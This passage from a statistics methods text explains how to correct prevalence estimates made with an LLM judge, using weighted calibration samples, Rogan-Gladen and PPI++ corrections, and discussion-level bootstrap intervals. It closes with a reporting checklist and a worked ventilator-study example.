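Leaving out the weights can make a judge seem to catch far more omissions than it does. Suppose coders read all 120 flagged summaries and a random 110 of the 880 unflagged ones. They find omissions in 80 of the flagged summaries and 15 of the unflagged ones. Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 80 of 95 omissions, or 84%. But each unflagged summary in the sample represents eight, so the 15 omissions represent 120, and the judge's sensitivity is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The unweighted specificity is 70% instead of 95%,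 and putting both unweighted figures into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative share of summaries with omissions.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this kind of sampling to measure how common rule-breaking posts are. A separate model gives each post a risk score, and riskier posts have a higher, known chance of selection. This raised the share of violations in the samples six- to elevenfold. In a simulation, moderate oversampling narrowed the interval by about 46%, but very aggressive oversampling made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate oversampling did, because a few posts with huge weights dominated the estimate. Dobi and colleagues also use the same weighted sampling to choose texts for human validation, since conveniently chosen examples may be easier.

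False alarms matter most when the thing being counted is rare. If 6% of utterances are dissent, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag about 4.8 real objections and 4.7 false ones in every 100 utterances. Coders therefore need to check enough utterances without dissent to estimate the specificity well, even though most of those checks will find nothing.

Intervals also have to account for the similarity between utterances from the same discussion. Suppose a study has 40 discussions with 30 utterances each, and the correlation between labels within a discussion is 0.1. The variance is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, times what it would be if the utterances were independent. The 1,200 utterances therefore carry about as much information as 308 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the correlation will be about half as wide as it should be.

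A bootstrap that resamples whole discussions accounts for this. The analyst draws 40 discussions with replacement, keeps all the data from each (utterances, summaries, and human and judge labels), and recalculates the error rates, the corrected shares and the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the calibration sample comes from separate discussions, the analyst resamples it separately, as Fiedler does. When comparing two summarisers, the analyst should keep both summaries of a discussion together.

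PPI++ can be adapted to this structure. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) combines the method with resampling and uses a first round of draws to choose λ. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) applies PPI++ to messages grouped by the person who wrote them, and sets λ for the messages, the people, or both. In a study of discussions, utterances would replace messages and discussions would replace people.

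### What another team needs

Fiedler's checklist for reports asks for the name of the estimator, the design of the calibration sample, the judge's error rates, and a statement of which sources of chance the intervals cover. Dobi and colleagues store the sampling weights and the versions of the model, prompt and policy with every run. For a study of minority positions, a report should state:

- the target, the codebook, and when the analyst counted the minority
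- the judge's model version, its full prompt, and the rule that turns its output into a flag
- how the analyst chose the texts for human coding, with the selection probabilities, and how well the coders agreed before resolving their differences
- the number of texts in each combination of coder's label and judge's label, separately for each summariser, each side, and hedged and plain wording
- the raw flagged counts next to the corrected rates
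- the correction method, the value of λ if there is one, and the unit of resampling

The original labels should be available too, with an identifier for each discussion, because nobody can resample whole discussions from a table of totals.

The core result of the ventilator study fits in a few lines: "The judge flagged 120 of 1,000 summaries for omitting the minority position. In a random sample of 100 others, coders found 20 omissions. The judge had flagged 8 of those 20 and 4 of the remaining 80. We estimate with PPI++ that 20% of summaries omit the position (95% interval 13% to 27%)." With one summary per discussion, another team could recalculate the estimate and its interval from these numbers, or apply Rogan-Gladen and see how much wider the interval becomes.
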